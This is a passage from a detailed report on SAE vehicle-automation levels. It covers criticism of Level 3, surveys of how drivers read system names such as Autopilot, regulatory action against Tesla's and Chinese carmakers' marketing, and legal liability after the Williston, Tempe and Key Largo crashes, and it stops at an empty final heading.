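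The best design works much like the German motorway pilot, so the 2016 levels did not cover it either. Inagaki and Sheridan proposed that SAE either restore its 2014 version of Level 4 as an extra level between 3 and 4, or rewrite Level 3 so that the car performs the fallback when the person does not. They also suggested that the car begin to brake gently as it makes the request, which would give the person more time and a physical sign that something had changed.

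SAE did not add a level, but its 2021 text permits a last-resort stop at Level 3. Makers can therefore build something close to what Inagaki and Sheridan wanted, though the definition still doesn't require it.

### Koopman's criticisms

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that if a maker guarantees its Level 3 car will always reach a minimal risk condition when the user does not respond, whatever goes wrong, the car is by definition Level 4. Every true Level 3 feature therefore depends, in at least some situations, on a person who is allowed not to watch. In 2021 Koopman advised that a company might as well build Level 4.

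This advice is expensive for a carmaker to follow because Level 4 needs backup power and computing. A company that sells Level 3 saves some of that cost and relies on the user to handle the remaining failures.

Koopman doesn't think Level 4 guarantees good design either. A car could pull over every kilometre, wait for someone to drive it back into traffic, and still meet the Level 4 definition. A car stopped on the hard shoulder while its occupant wakes from a nap is also not necessarily safe. He has argued for years that J3016 is not a safety standard, and has proposed describing cars to the public by four modes (assistive, supervised, automated and autonomous) that focus on the person's duty.

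### The moral crumple zone

People may be blamed for failing to take over in time even if they can't reliably do it. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, named this the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that crushes in a collision to protect the people inside. Here the person takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technical system.

Her evidence comes largely from aviation. She and Tim Hwang studied the history of autopilots and of responsibility for accidents involving them. They concluded that control had shifted towards automated systems, while responsibility had stayed with the pilot. Elish later examined Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the readings disagreed, and the autopilot disconnected. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. Elish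 argued that public accounts focused on the pilots' errors and gave too little weight to the automation that had left them with an unfamiliar problem at short notice.

The crew would have scored well on takeover time, since a pilot had the controls within seconds of the disconnection. But they never worked out what was happening, although the aircraft stayed in the air for more than four minutes afterwards. Bainbridge had predicted this sort of difficulty in 1983, and the drivers who stared at the rubbish bag had a much simpler version of it.

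The case is weaker as proof that the blame was unfair. The pilots were trained professionals with working controls, and official investigators criticised equipment and training as well as the crew. A handful of well-known accidents also can't show how often people take blame for systems they barely controlled. Answering that requires the record of actual cases, including the Uber and Tesla crashes. Still, if an airline crew can fail in this way, it is hard to expect more of an untrained car owner who has six seconds to take over.

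### Do the levels cause the problem?

Criticism of Level 3 tends to mix two complaints, that the scale itself does harm and that it accurately describes a bad way to divide the work between driver and car. The Autopian's *Level 3 autonomy is confusing garbage* calls Level 3 "even more confusing and deeply flawed than Level 2", which could mean either. Getting rid of the scale should help with the first problem, but drivers would have the same trouble with a bad division of work under any other name.

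The experiments support the second complaint. They tested people on particular tasks, and none compared the same car with and without a stated level of automation. The drivers on the Swedish track had plain instructions about what to watch for, so a clearer label would probably not have helped them. Bainbridge described the difficulty decades before cars had numbered levels of automation.

The scale may have made things worse, but showing that a company chose a risky design because J3016 had a name for it would take evidence from inside the company. Numbering Level 3 between Levels 2 and 4 can make it look like the natural next product, much as the American armed services treated Sheridan's scale as a ladder to climb. For some years the definitions also did not provide for the request that Inagaki and Sheridan thought best, though carmakers fitted automatic stops to Level 3 cars anyway.

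Defenders of J3016 reply that it assigns roles and doesn't guarantee that people will perform them. In the 2016 table of roles, which Inagaki (2016) reproduced in a lecture, a Level 2 driver "supervises the driving automation system" and takes over the whole task immediately "whenever required or desired". The reply is fair as far as SAE is concerned, but it leaves the maker or a regulator to find out whether ordinary people can perform this role before the system goes on sale.

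Driver monitoring offers a partial remedy. A camera can detect that a Level 3 user has fallen asleep or left the seat, and the car can then wake them or stop while it still has time. At Level 2, the car can alert a driver who looks away. The standard described in IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* is an alert through two senses, such as sight and hearing, within ten seconds, and a third kind of alert or an emergency slowdown before 20 seconds. Lexus's Teammate did better, with alerts after four seconds and a slowdown after 16. But a car at 130 km/h travels 361 metres in ten seconds, so even a system that meets the standard can let the car go a long way unsupervised. Drivers also learn to satisfy the monitor, as the Tesla volunteers did, and a camera can't detect whether a driver looking at an obstacle has understood that the car won't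 brake.

Some designs try to keep drivers involved instead of monitoring them. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey in which owners whose cars let them steer a little without switching the system off were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would take their hands off the wheel. Survey answers may differ from behavior on the road, and keeping their hands on the wheel did not help drivers on the test track. Researchers have also tried reversing the roles in a simulator, with the person driving and the computer taking over only when eye tracking shows that the person is distracted.

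A better argument for Level 3 features is that their makers limit the speeds and conditions in which they work. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, for example, at first worked only up to 60 km/h on suitable German motorways. At 60 km/h instead of 130, the person in the lorry example has a little over a second more to respond, and if they are still too late, the collision has roughly a fifth of the energy. A car with data on where the motorway ends can also ask the person to take over well in advance, and drivers in Merat and colleagues' study steered more steadily when they knew the handover was coming. These limits help much less with sudden failures such as a burst tyre.

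## What drivers and the public took the levels to mean, 2016 to 2026

More than a quarter of the drivers on the Swedish test track crashed despite clear instructions. Most car owners get less instruction than those drivers did. They learn about a feature from its name, advertisements, the news, or a salesperson who mentions "Level 2", and some never open the manual.

### Do people understand the six categories?

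*Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types* (Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues, July 2018) tested whether plainer categories than SAE's would give people a better idea of their own role when using driving automation. The team came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab and the magazine publisher Consumer Reports. Of the 292 people who completed the online survey, 111 saw SAE's names and definitions and 181 saw one of three versions of the plainer categories.

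For each category, people read the name and definition and ticked the tasks they would still perform: braking and accelerating, steering, monitoring the surroundings, responding in an emergency, or none of these. With one point per box, the average score was 2.77 out of 5, which the researchers called low to moderate. That may be generous, since flipping a coin for every box would average 2.5.

The consumer terms did significantly better than SAE's in two of the six categories, worse in two, and about the same in two. The clearest gain came from calling Level 1 "assisted driving" instead of "driver assistance". The other gain was for "self-driving test vehicle", which the researchers compared with Level 3 although the term means a prototype supervised by a professional. Calling Level 2 "supervised driving" made no significant difference. People scored about 2.6 on it, even though the definition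 in front of them said the technology required human supervision.

They did worst on the consumer version of Level 4, a car that does all the driving in limited conditions such as motorways. Average scores ran from 1.35 to 1.62, well below what flipping a coin would give, so many people must have ticked tasks that the car would be doing. They may have been erring on the side of caution by thinking of the rest of the trip, which they would have to drive themselves.

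People did best at the two ends of the scale, so Seppelt and colleagues proposed telling the public only whether they are "driving" or "riding". Driving would cover every feature that needs a driver in the seat, and riding would cover cars meant to work without one. A Level 3 car would presumably count as driving, which is the safer mistake but hides the feature its buyer paid extra for. The survey did not test the two words. Its respondents were also volunteers with an average age of just over 60, so the scores are at best a rough guide to drivers in general.

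### What a name suggests

In 2018 the US insurers' institute, IIHS, surveyed 2,005 drivers by telephone about five Level 2 systems. Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, describes the sample as nationally representative. Each driver heard the names of two systems, chosen at random, and said which activities they thought would be safe while each system was on. The interviewers didn't mention the brands or describe what the systems did.

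IIHS's *Knowledge gap* (2019) found that 48% of respondents thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", Tesla's name for its system. For the other four names the figure was 33% or less, and for "Traffic Jam Assist" it was 21%. Six per cent thought they could take a nap with Autopilot on, against 3% for the others. Far fewer people thought it safe to let go with "Super Cruise" than with "Autopilot", although Cadillac's Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers who let go of the wheel, because it tracked their eyes instead.

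The gap between the names is not purely an effect of the words. Many people will have known whose system Autopilot was, and some will have seen reports of Tesla owners misusing it. News of fatal crashes ought to have made people more careful, but enthusiastic coverage could have done the opposite. The survey measured the word together with whatever people had heard about it. (They were not a reckless group. In IIHS's *MD CAV Driving automation research program* (2022), the figures for Autopilot show that only 68% thought it safe to talk to a passenger.)

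Research on generic words avoids the problem of reputation. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ilse Harms and others, which found that drivers felt less responsible for driving safely when a system's name contained "auto" or "automatic" instead of "assist" or "assistant". That is worrying when the driver's job is to supervise the system, though feeling less responsible doesn't necessarily mean watching the road less. Kim and colleagues also cite a review in which four of ten cars had a Level 2 feature with "pilot" in its name.

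A good name alone would not be enough. IIHS also showed 80 volunteers videos of the dashboard display in a 2017 Mercedes E-Class. Most of them, including those who had just had a short lesson on the icons, struggled to understand what was happening when the system failed to detect a vehicle that was still out of range. The car's Level 2 system was called Drive Pilot, the name Mercedes-Benz later gave to its Level 3 feature.

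### Numbers, names and news

None of these studies showed people the same feature with and without a level number. The AgeLab study used phrases such as "partial driving automation", and the telephone survey used brand names. They therefore provide fairly good evidence that names matter, but only indirect evidence about the numbers.

Kim and colleagues looked at owner's manuals for Level 2 systems from Tesla, Ford, Cadillac, BMW, Nissan and others, and found that the manuals used the makers' own names for the systems but didn't mention levels. The levels appeared in news stories, press releases, company websites and sales talk. A driver who is wondering whether to look away from the road has probably just pressed a button for "Autopilot" or "ProPilot", so the name seems more likely than the level to affect what the driver does next. The level seems more likely to affect what people expect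 carmakers to sell in a few years.

News and general advertising can mislead people on their own. In Harms and colleagues' study, 92% of consumers in Europe thought many brands already sold self-driving cars, although no Level 3 car had yet reached the European market. One company's choice of name can't explain why so many people believed this.

### From six classes to a road map

SAE warned that its levels were not a ranking, but people were unlikely to heed this once carmakers had brought the lower levels to market in numerical order, which made the next number look like the next product. According to Kim and colleagues, manufacturers use levels to set goals for new models and to advertise their progress. Kim and colleagues also summarise Erik Stayton and Jack Stilgoe's criticism that the scale implies automation grows in a straight line and that more of it is always better.

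Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who criticised Level 3, made a similar complaint in a 2022 essay after Argo AI, a Ford-backed developer of Level 4 cars, closed. He expected carmakers to describe their retreat from robotaxis as step-by-step progress from Level 2 to 3 to 4. In his view, each step is a different engineering problem. A car that lets its user look away must detect, almost without fail, when it is in a situation it can't handle, which a good Level 2 system need not do at all.

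The levels have defenders, who make a reasonable case. A carmaker planning a model several years ahead needs a short way to say what sort of car it wants, and engineers, designers and managers can all use "Level 3" for that. Kim and colleagues conclude that classifications are "instrumental in shaping the technological future" because they guide both development and regulation. Investors also need an agreed definition of Level 3 to compare forecasts and check them. For example, a 2025 paper from the Chinese research institute CCID cites a Goldman Sachs prediction that Level 3 cars will make up 10% of new cars sold worldwide by 2030.

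It is harder to say how much the levels helped. The experts in Kim and colleagues' workshop reported that engineers and policymakers start with levels but switch to specific features when the detailed work begins. The levels gave people a common way to describe their goals but were a poor guide to the order in which to pursue them. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reached Level 4 without first selling Level 2 or Level 3 cars.

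### Three forecasts

Companies also attached dates to the levels. Three well-known predictions fell due by the end of 2021:

| Forecast | Made | Due | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford: a Level 4 car without a steering wheel or pedals, in commercial ride-hailing | August 2016 | 2021 | Argo AI closed in 2022, and Ford turned to driver assistance and Level 3 |
| Tesla: a million robotaxis on the road | April 2019 | 2020 | Customers' cars had not become a million-strong robotaxi fleet |
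| Elon Musk: Level 5 | By March 2021 | End of 2021 | No carmaker sold a Level 5 car |

Ehsan (2026), in *Tesla Just Won in Court*, reports 1.48 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving in the second quarter of 2026. But Tesla had by then added "(Supervised)" to the name, and a car that needs its owner's constant attention can't earn money as a taxi on its own.

Driverless cars did arrive, though from other companies and in particular places. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 and was running commercial driverless rides in 2026. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo Cars Are Level 4 Automation*, still describes Level 5 as "so hard to achieve". Anyone who had predicted "Level 4 by 2021" without naming a company or a place could claim to have been right, and someone who had seen an airport shuttle decades earlier could claim that Level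 4 already existed. A forecast about Level 4 means little unless it includes where the cars will work and how many there will be.

Sceptics also had trouble predicting the timing. In his 2022 essay, Koopman asked readers to suppose that robotaxis would remain "more of a Disney-esque experience" than a profitable means of transport for some time. He was right about the carmakers' retreat, but Waymo continued to run robotaxis.

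### Level 2 with a plus sign

As Level 2 features improved, makers began to advertise "Level 2+" and later "Level 2++". "Level 2+" usually means a more capable system, often one that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, and "Level 2++" usually adds navigation through city streets. Neither term has an official definition. J3016 forbids both, along with fractional levels, because the driver of a Level 2++ car must supervise as constantly as the driver of a basic Level 2 car.

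The "Level 2+" label appeals to makers because two features can both be Level 2 even though one only follows a lane and the other can cross a city, and the company with the better one wants buyers to know. Kim and colleagues, who give the suppliers ZF and Mobileye as examples, observe that the plus implies something close to Level 3. The maker gets some of Level 3's prestige, while the driver must still supervise. Mercedes-Benz, an early seller of Level 3, later moved towards features of this kind.

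Koopman (2024), in *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation*, proposed making the label "Level 2+" official. It would apply to features that do everything Level 2 requires and can also move from one road to another, by turning at a junction or taking a slip road. Changing lanes on the same road would not count. Lawmakers would then regulate Level 2+ the same way as Level 3.

Koopman argues that the better a car drives, the harder it is to keep watching it, and that a car that turns at junctions gives the driver more to watch. The driver may not know that the car is about to pull out in front of oncoming traffic until it has started to move. Koopman thinks such a car should keep everyone safe until the driver has re-engaged, which might take 10 or 30 seconds. That is much closer to what a Level 3 car must do.

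The test is easier to apply than J3016, because an inspector can see whether a car turned at a junction without asking what its maker intended. Under it, California would have regulated Tesla's city-streets feature, regardless of what Tesla's letters said about Level 2. But the test doesn't match the danger very closely. The Volvo on the test track only had to follow another car along one road, and 28% of its drivers still hit the obstacle. A simple motorway feature could make drivers as inattentive as a sophisticated urban one, and it would still be classed as ordinary Level 2.

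Koopman's proposal to add Level 2+ is slightly odd, since he wrote in 2022 that no government should put SAE levels into safety regulations. He says legislators were already doing so, and that adding Level 2+ to their bills was the quickest way to bring these cars under control.

### California's case against Tesla's advertising

Tesla had used the name Autopilot since 2014 and Full Self-Driving Capability since 2016. California's DMV opened an investigation into Tesla in May 2021 and filed a complaint against it in July 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). The DMV objected to both names and to Tesla's statement that the system was designed to make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

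That statement was awkward for Tesla because the company had told the same department in writing that its city-streets feature would stay at Level 2. A feature designed to make whole trips without a driver would be at Level 4 or 5.

In December 2023, Tesla argued in its defence that the DMV had known about the names for years and had implicitly approved them by doing nothing. It also argued that the state's advertising rules restricted truthful speech protected by the US Constitution. In June 2024, an administrative judge refused to dismiss the case but did not rule on its merits, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024).

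After a five-day hearing in July 2025, the judge found both names misleading. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* quotes the decision, which found that "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers and that "Full Self-Driving" was "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state.

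The DMV adopted the findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing licence and gave the company 60 days to deal with its use of the term "Autopilot" before its dealer licence was at risk (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla ended Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026. On 17 February, the department announced that Tesla had stopped using the word in its California marketing and would keep its licences (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

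The case that began in 2021 thus ended with no suspension and two changes of wording. One of these, the change to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", had come earlier. The new name is more accurate, but the AgeLab respondents who read about "supervised driving" had little idea which tasks would be theirs, so the added word may do little by itself to clarify the driver's role.

In a complaint dated 13 February, Tesla had meanwhile asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to set aside the DMV's order (Konnath, 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). It argued, among other things, that the department had never proved that consumers were confused. According to Electrek, however, Tesla's own polling expert had found that the names at least partly confused about a third of buyers. That is a large share when the misunderstanding is about whether to watch the road.

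Buyers have found it harder to sue as a group. In a separate suit, they alleged that Tesla had falsely advertised cars sold since October 2016 as having all the hardware needed for full self-driving. On 16 October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a class. Ehsan explains that Tesla's statement about the hardware was on a web page about Autopilot that customers could skip, so the buyers could not show that all of them had seen it. The court did not decide whether the statement was true, and the case continues. A class action over a product's name might do better, since every buyer sees the name.

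### China's official names and advertising rules

China's 2021 national classification, GB/T 40429, broadly parallels the SAE levels, as *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) notes, but it has a better name for Level 2, "combined driver assistance". SAE calls Level 2 "partial driving automation", which could easily suggest that the car drives itself some of the time.

Carmakers still advertised "smart driving" despite the official term. In March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 crashed in Anhui province, killing people on board. Li (2025), in *STRICTER CONTROLS IMPOSED ON MARKETING OF SMART DRIVING CARS*, reports that the car had been travelling at 116 km/h on a motorway at night with its driver assistance on. A teacher in Tianjin who had admired the model told the newspaper that many carmakers' campaigns were "nothing but lies".

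At a meeting on 16 April, the industry ministry told nearly 60 representatives of carmakers to test their systems properly, state the limits clearly and stop exaggerating, according to Xiao (2025), in *Chinese Regulator Forbids Carmakers From Overhyping Smart Driving Features*. A transcript of the meeting went further than the public statement. According to Table.Media's *Driving assistance features* (2025), the transcript said that advertisements for driver assistance could no longer use "smart driving" or "autonomous driving". Officials also wanted to curb the phrases "valet parking", "one-click summon" and "eyes-off", according to Sixth Tone's *China Tells Carmakers* (2025).

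In August 2025, China's market regulator proposed further rules that would bar companies from implying that assisted driving is equivalent to autonomous driving, or from exaggerating performance in ways that might encourage unsafe speeds (China Daily's *China proposes tighter rules on marketing of assisted driving features*). In September, the industry ministry published a draft safety standard stating that Level 2 systems are not autonomous driving systems. *China proposes national safety standards for level-2 driver assistance systems* (Li, 2025) describes this as partly an answer to slogans such as "zero takeover". From early 2027, a simpler British rule will reserve eight terms, including "self-driving", for vehicles authorised to drive themselves.

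China issued the final standard, GB 47955-2026, in July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Reports differ on whether it covers advertising. Internet Info Agency's *China Mandates Two L2 ADAS National Standards, Phased Implementation from 2027* (2026) lists marketing claims among the subjects the standard covers. The government's account, in Hunan Today's *China Issues Mandatory Standard for Combined Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), mentions user instructions and training but not advertisements. Either way, careful wording will not be enough for makers to comply, because the tests include track trials, road trials and a review of documents.

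The standard also divides Level 2 into systems that keep to one lane, systems that can change lanes, and systems that follow a navigation route. The third kind is close to what Koopman wanted to call Level 2+, and more than 30% of new cars in China had it in 2026. China gave it separate safety requirements but left it at Level 2, with the driver still responsible for watching the road. The industry calls it NOA. The government's text explains the abbreviation as "navigation-assisted driving", but the trade site Gasgoo spells it out as "Navigate on Autopilot" in *China issues safety requirements for combined ADAS systems in intelligent connected vehicles*.

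## Who was held responsible after crashes, 2016 to 2026

California acted against Tesla's advertising without having to show that the word "Autopilot" had hurt anyone. The questions are harder after a fatal crash, and several bodies address them separately. Safety investigators look for causes, prosecutors decide whether someone committed a crime, and a civil jury may divide the fault between the parties and award money. They can reach quite different conclusions about the same crash.

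### Florida, 2016: a lorry across the road

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a lorry turned left across a dual carriageway in front of a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. The car hit the trailer at 74 mph and went under it, which tore off the car's roof and killed the Tesla's driver. It was a clear day, and a witness said nothing had blocked either driver's view.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, classed Autopilot as Level 2. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) reconstructs the trip from the car's data. The driver raised the cruising speed 1 minute 51 seconds before the impact and did nothing after that, neither steering nor braking. The software never identified the lorry, so the car didn't slow down or give a warning.

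Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven messages telling him to hold the wheel and sounded a chime after six of them. He always responded before the second, louder chime.

The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention, which came from relying too much on the automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting him stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against. According to the owner's manual, the steering feature was for roads with slip roads and no crossing traffic, but Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere. The NTSB recommended that makers of Level 2 systems prevent drivers from using them outside the conditions they were designed for, and find a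 better test of attention than pressure on the steering wheel.

The legal consequences were much smaller. The Florida Highway Patrol cited the lorry driver for a non-criminal traffic violation. A blood test found traces of cannabis, but the NTSB could not tell whether the drug had affected his driving. The federal regulator, NHTSA, found no defect in Tesla's crash-avoidance systems. None of the companies NHTSA asked had designed emergency braking for crossing traffic in cars up to the 2016 model year.

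The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of evidence in damages suits. A family suing Tesla therefore couldn't show a jury the NTSB's finding about Autopilot's design.

Tesla changed the software that September. Above 45 mph, the first warning came after two or three minutes without hands on the wheel, instead of up to five. After three warnings, the software locked drivers out of the steering feature for up to an hour. By comparison, a UN rule due to take effect in 2018 would require a warning after 15 seconds.

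### Arizona, 2018: Uber and its test driver

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's driving system, and Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber test driver, was behind the wheel.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes the system's "intent" as Level 4, since Uber was developing it to drive a mapped route by itself. Houck's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law student's article about the case, calls the same car Level 3. J3016 classifies prototypes by their intended design, which supports the NTSB's description. Under either classification, Vasquez's job was to watch the road constantly and intervene, much like a Level 2 driver.

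The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and its cameras:

| Seconds before impact | What the system did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drove at about 44 mph | Looked down |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle that would stay out of the car's lane | Kept looking down |
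| 1.5 | Detected an unknown object partly in the lane and planned to steer round it | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held off braking for one second | Looked up with about 1 second left |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown | Looked ahead |
| 0.02 | Disengaged | Turned the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so it never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement, so it repeatedly failed to predict her path.

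Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The system gave Vasquez no alert during that second. If the system could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, it slowed the car gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. Uber had also set Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the test system was driving.

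The car travelled roughly 22 metres in the last 1.2 seconds before impact. At the braking rate that Tempe police calculated for that car and road, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop, plus the short distance it covered before the brakes took hold. Full braking at that point would probably have made the impact much slower, even if it did not prevent it.

Vasquez had spent 34% of the driving time looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. According to the NTSB, phone records showed she was streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at an Uber messaging program on a work phone.

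The NTSB named the test driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and thought an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also listed several failings by Uber as contributing factors. The company had assessed risks poorly and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to watch a system less carefully when it rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one. Cameras filmed the test drivers, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

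Prosecutors treated the company and its employee separately. The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. That county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, but gave no reasons. She sent the rest of the case back and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driving seat "would or should have seen". Insurance Journal (2019) reported that police had already called the crash "entirely avoidable".

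Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) describes the hearing. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car without a second employee, and that a crash was inevitable. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez "had one job and one job only". Because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed those arguments.

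### California, 2019: a Tesla owner on trial

In December 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and hit another car, killing two people. In 2022 prosecutors charged the Tesla's driver with vehicular manslaughter. NHPR reported that this was believed to be the first felony case against a motorist using partial automation. The driver later pleaded no contest and received probation.

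Although the Californian and Arizonan systems were two SAE levels apart, prosecutors treated both people charged as drivers who should have been watching the road. The Tesla owner had that duty because Autopilot was only driver assistance, and Vasquez had it because supervising the car was her job.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot engaged, when he dropped his phone. He bent to look for it, and the car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured. Her family and Angulo sued Tesla for product liability, and the case reached a federal jury in Miami in 2025.

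Besides looking away, McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he drove past a stop sign. These details come from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla's appeal and so gives one side of the case. The brief also says Tesla had warned owners that Autopilot would not prevent a crash in such circumstances.

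The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate and that the car should have had three things it lacked:

- geofencing, which would have stopped McGee from using Autopilot on that road
- a camera to check that he was watching the road
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

Florida courts have two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Under both tests, courts judge a car by what was known when the maker built it.

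The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that none of the three technologies was standard in 2019. This is a good defence for braking, because emergency braking in cars only a few years older could not handle crossing traffic. A car that reacts to objects outside its lane may also brake unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision.

The defence is weaker on geofencing and cameras. After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked Tesla and other makers to restrict Level 2 systems to suitable roads and to monitor drivers better. It noted in 2017 that cars could already detect whether a road was suitable, and that the 2018 Cadillac CT6 would have a camera facing the driver. Tesla therefore had notice of both problems before it built McGee's car.

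It is harder to show that either safeguard would have prevented the crash. With Autopilot off, McGee could still have dropped his phone, kept his foot on the accelerator and hit the SUV. The plaintiffs' case depends on the idea that he would have been more careful if he had not thought the car was helping him.

Tesla's marketing supported that idea. In his closing argument, the plaintiffs' lawyer Brett Schreiber said that using the name Autopilot showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Jurors also heard about Elon Musk's public claims for the system. Tesla later argued that this was unfair, but the judge disagreed (Electrek, 2026).

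In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee mostly to blame. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement.

An earlier jury, in Riverside County, California, had sided with Tesla. In October 2023 it found no manufacturing defect in the Model 3 of Micah Lee, who died after the car swerved off a motorway in 2019 and hit a tree. Tesla said that Lee had been drinking, and disputed that Autopilot was on. The two verdicts are compatible because a manufacturing defect is a fault in one particular car. The Florida plaintiffs said that Tesla had designed and described the whole model badly, so they did not need to prove that McGee's car had malfunctioned.

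### How the damages add up

The Florida jury put the total harm at $129 million. Tesla owes 33% of that, or $42.57 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. These are compensatory damages, which make up for a loss. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others, for a total of about $243 million.

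Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory award. The trial judge, Beth Bloom, applied the limit to the full $129 million in compensatory damages, which would allow up to $387 million in punitive damages. Tesla's supporters want to apply it to Tesla's own share, which would lower the maximum to $127.71 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce gives the example of a company that is 1% responsible for $1 million of harm. The company would pay $10,000 in compensation but, on Bloom's reading, could owe $3 million in punitive damages.

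The US Constitution also sets limits. Courts consider how bad the conduct was, how far the punishment exceeds the harm, and what civil penalties exist for similar conduct. The Supreme Court has suggested that when compensation is already large, punitive damages should perhaps only match it. Tesla's bill therefore depends heavily on the appeal:

| If the appeals court … | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla pays |
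|---|---|---|---|
| upholds everything | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| applies Florida's limit to Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| allows punitive damages only equal to that share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| strikes out punitive damages | $42.57m | $0 | $42.57m |
| enters judgment for Tesla | $0 | $0 | $0 |

It could also order a new trial.

### The appeal

In late August 2025, Tesla asked Bloom to throw out the verdict (Fortune, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025). She refused in a decision made public on 20 February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments (Insurance Journal, 2026).

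Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. On 9 July 2026, several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to find for Tesla, order a new trial, or at least cut the punitive award to three times compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. In *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation challenged only the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August, and there was no news of a ruling by early December.

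Tesla's best argument against punitive damages comes from another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*, in which a driver died in 2019 when his car ran under a lorry. In 2025 a Florida appeals court refused to let the plaintiff seek punitive damages. It reasoned that Autopilot was state of the art and met industry and regulatory standards, and that Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. The court concluded that the plaintiff therefore could not show that Tesla had reason to expect deaths or serious injuries from its "SAE Level 2 driving assistance features". Federal courts applying Florida law normally follow such decisions unless they have good reason to think the state's supreme court would disagree.

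*Banner* is less help to Tesla on the $42.57 million in compensatory damages, because a company can be liable for a defective product without having behaved badly enough to deserve punishment.

### How the level entered the arguments

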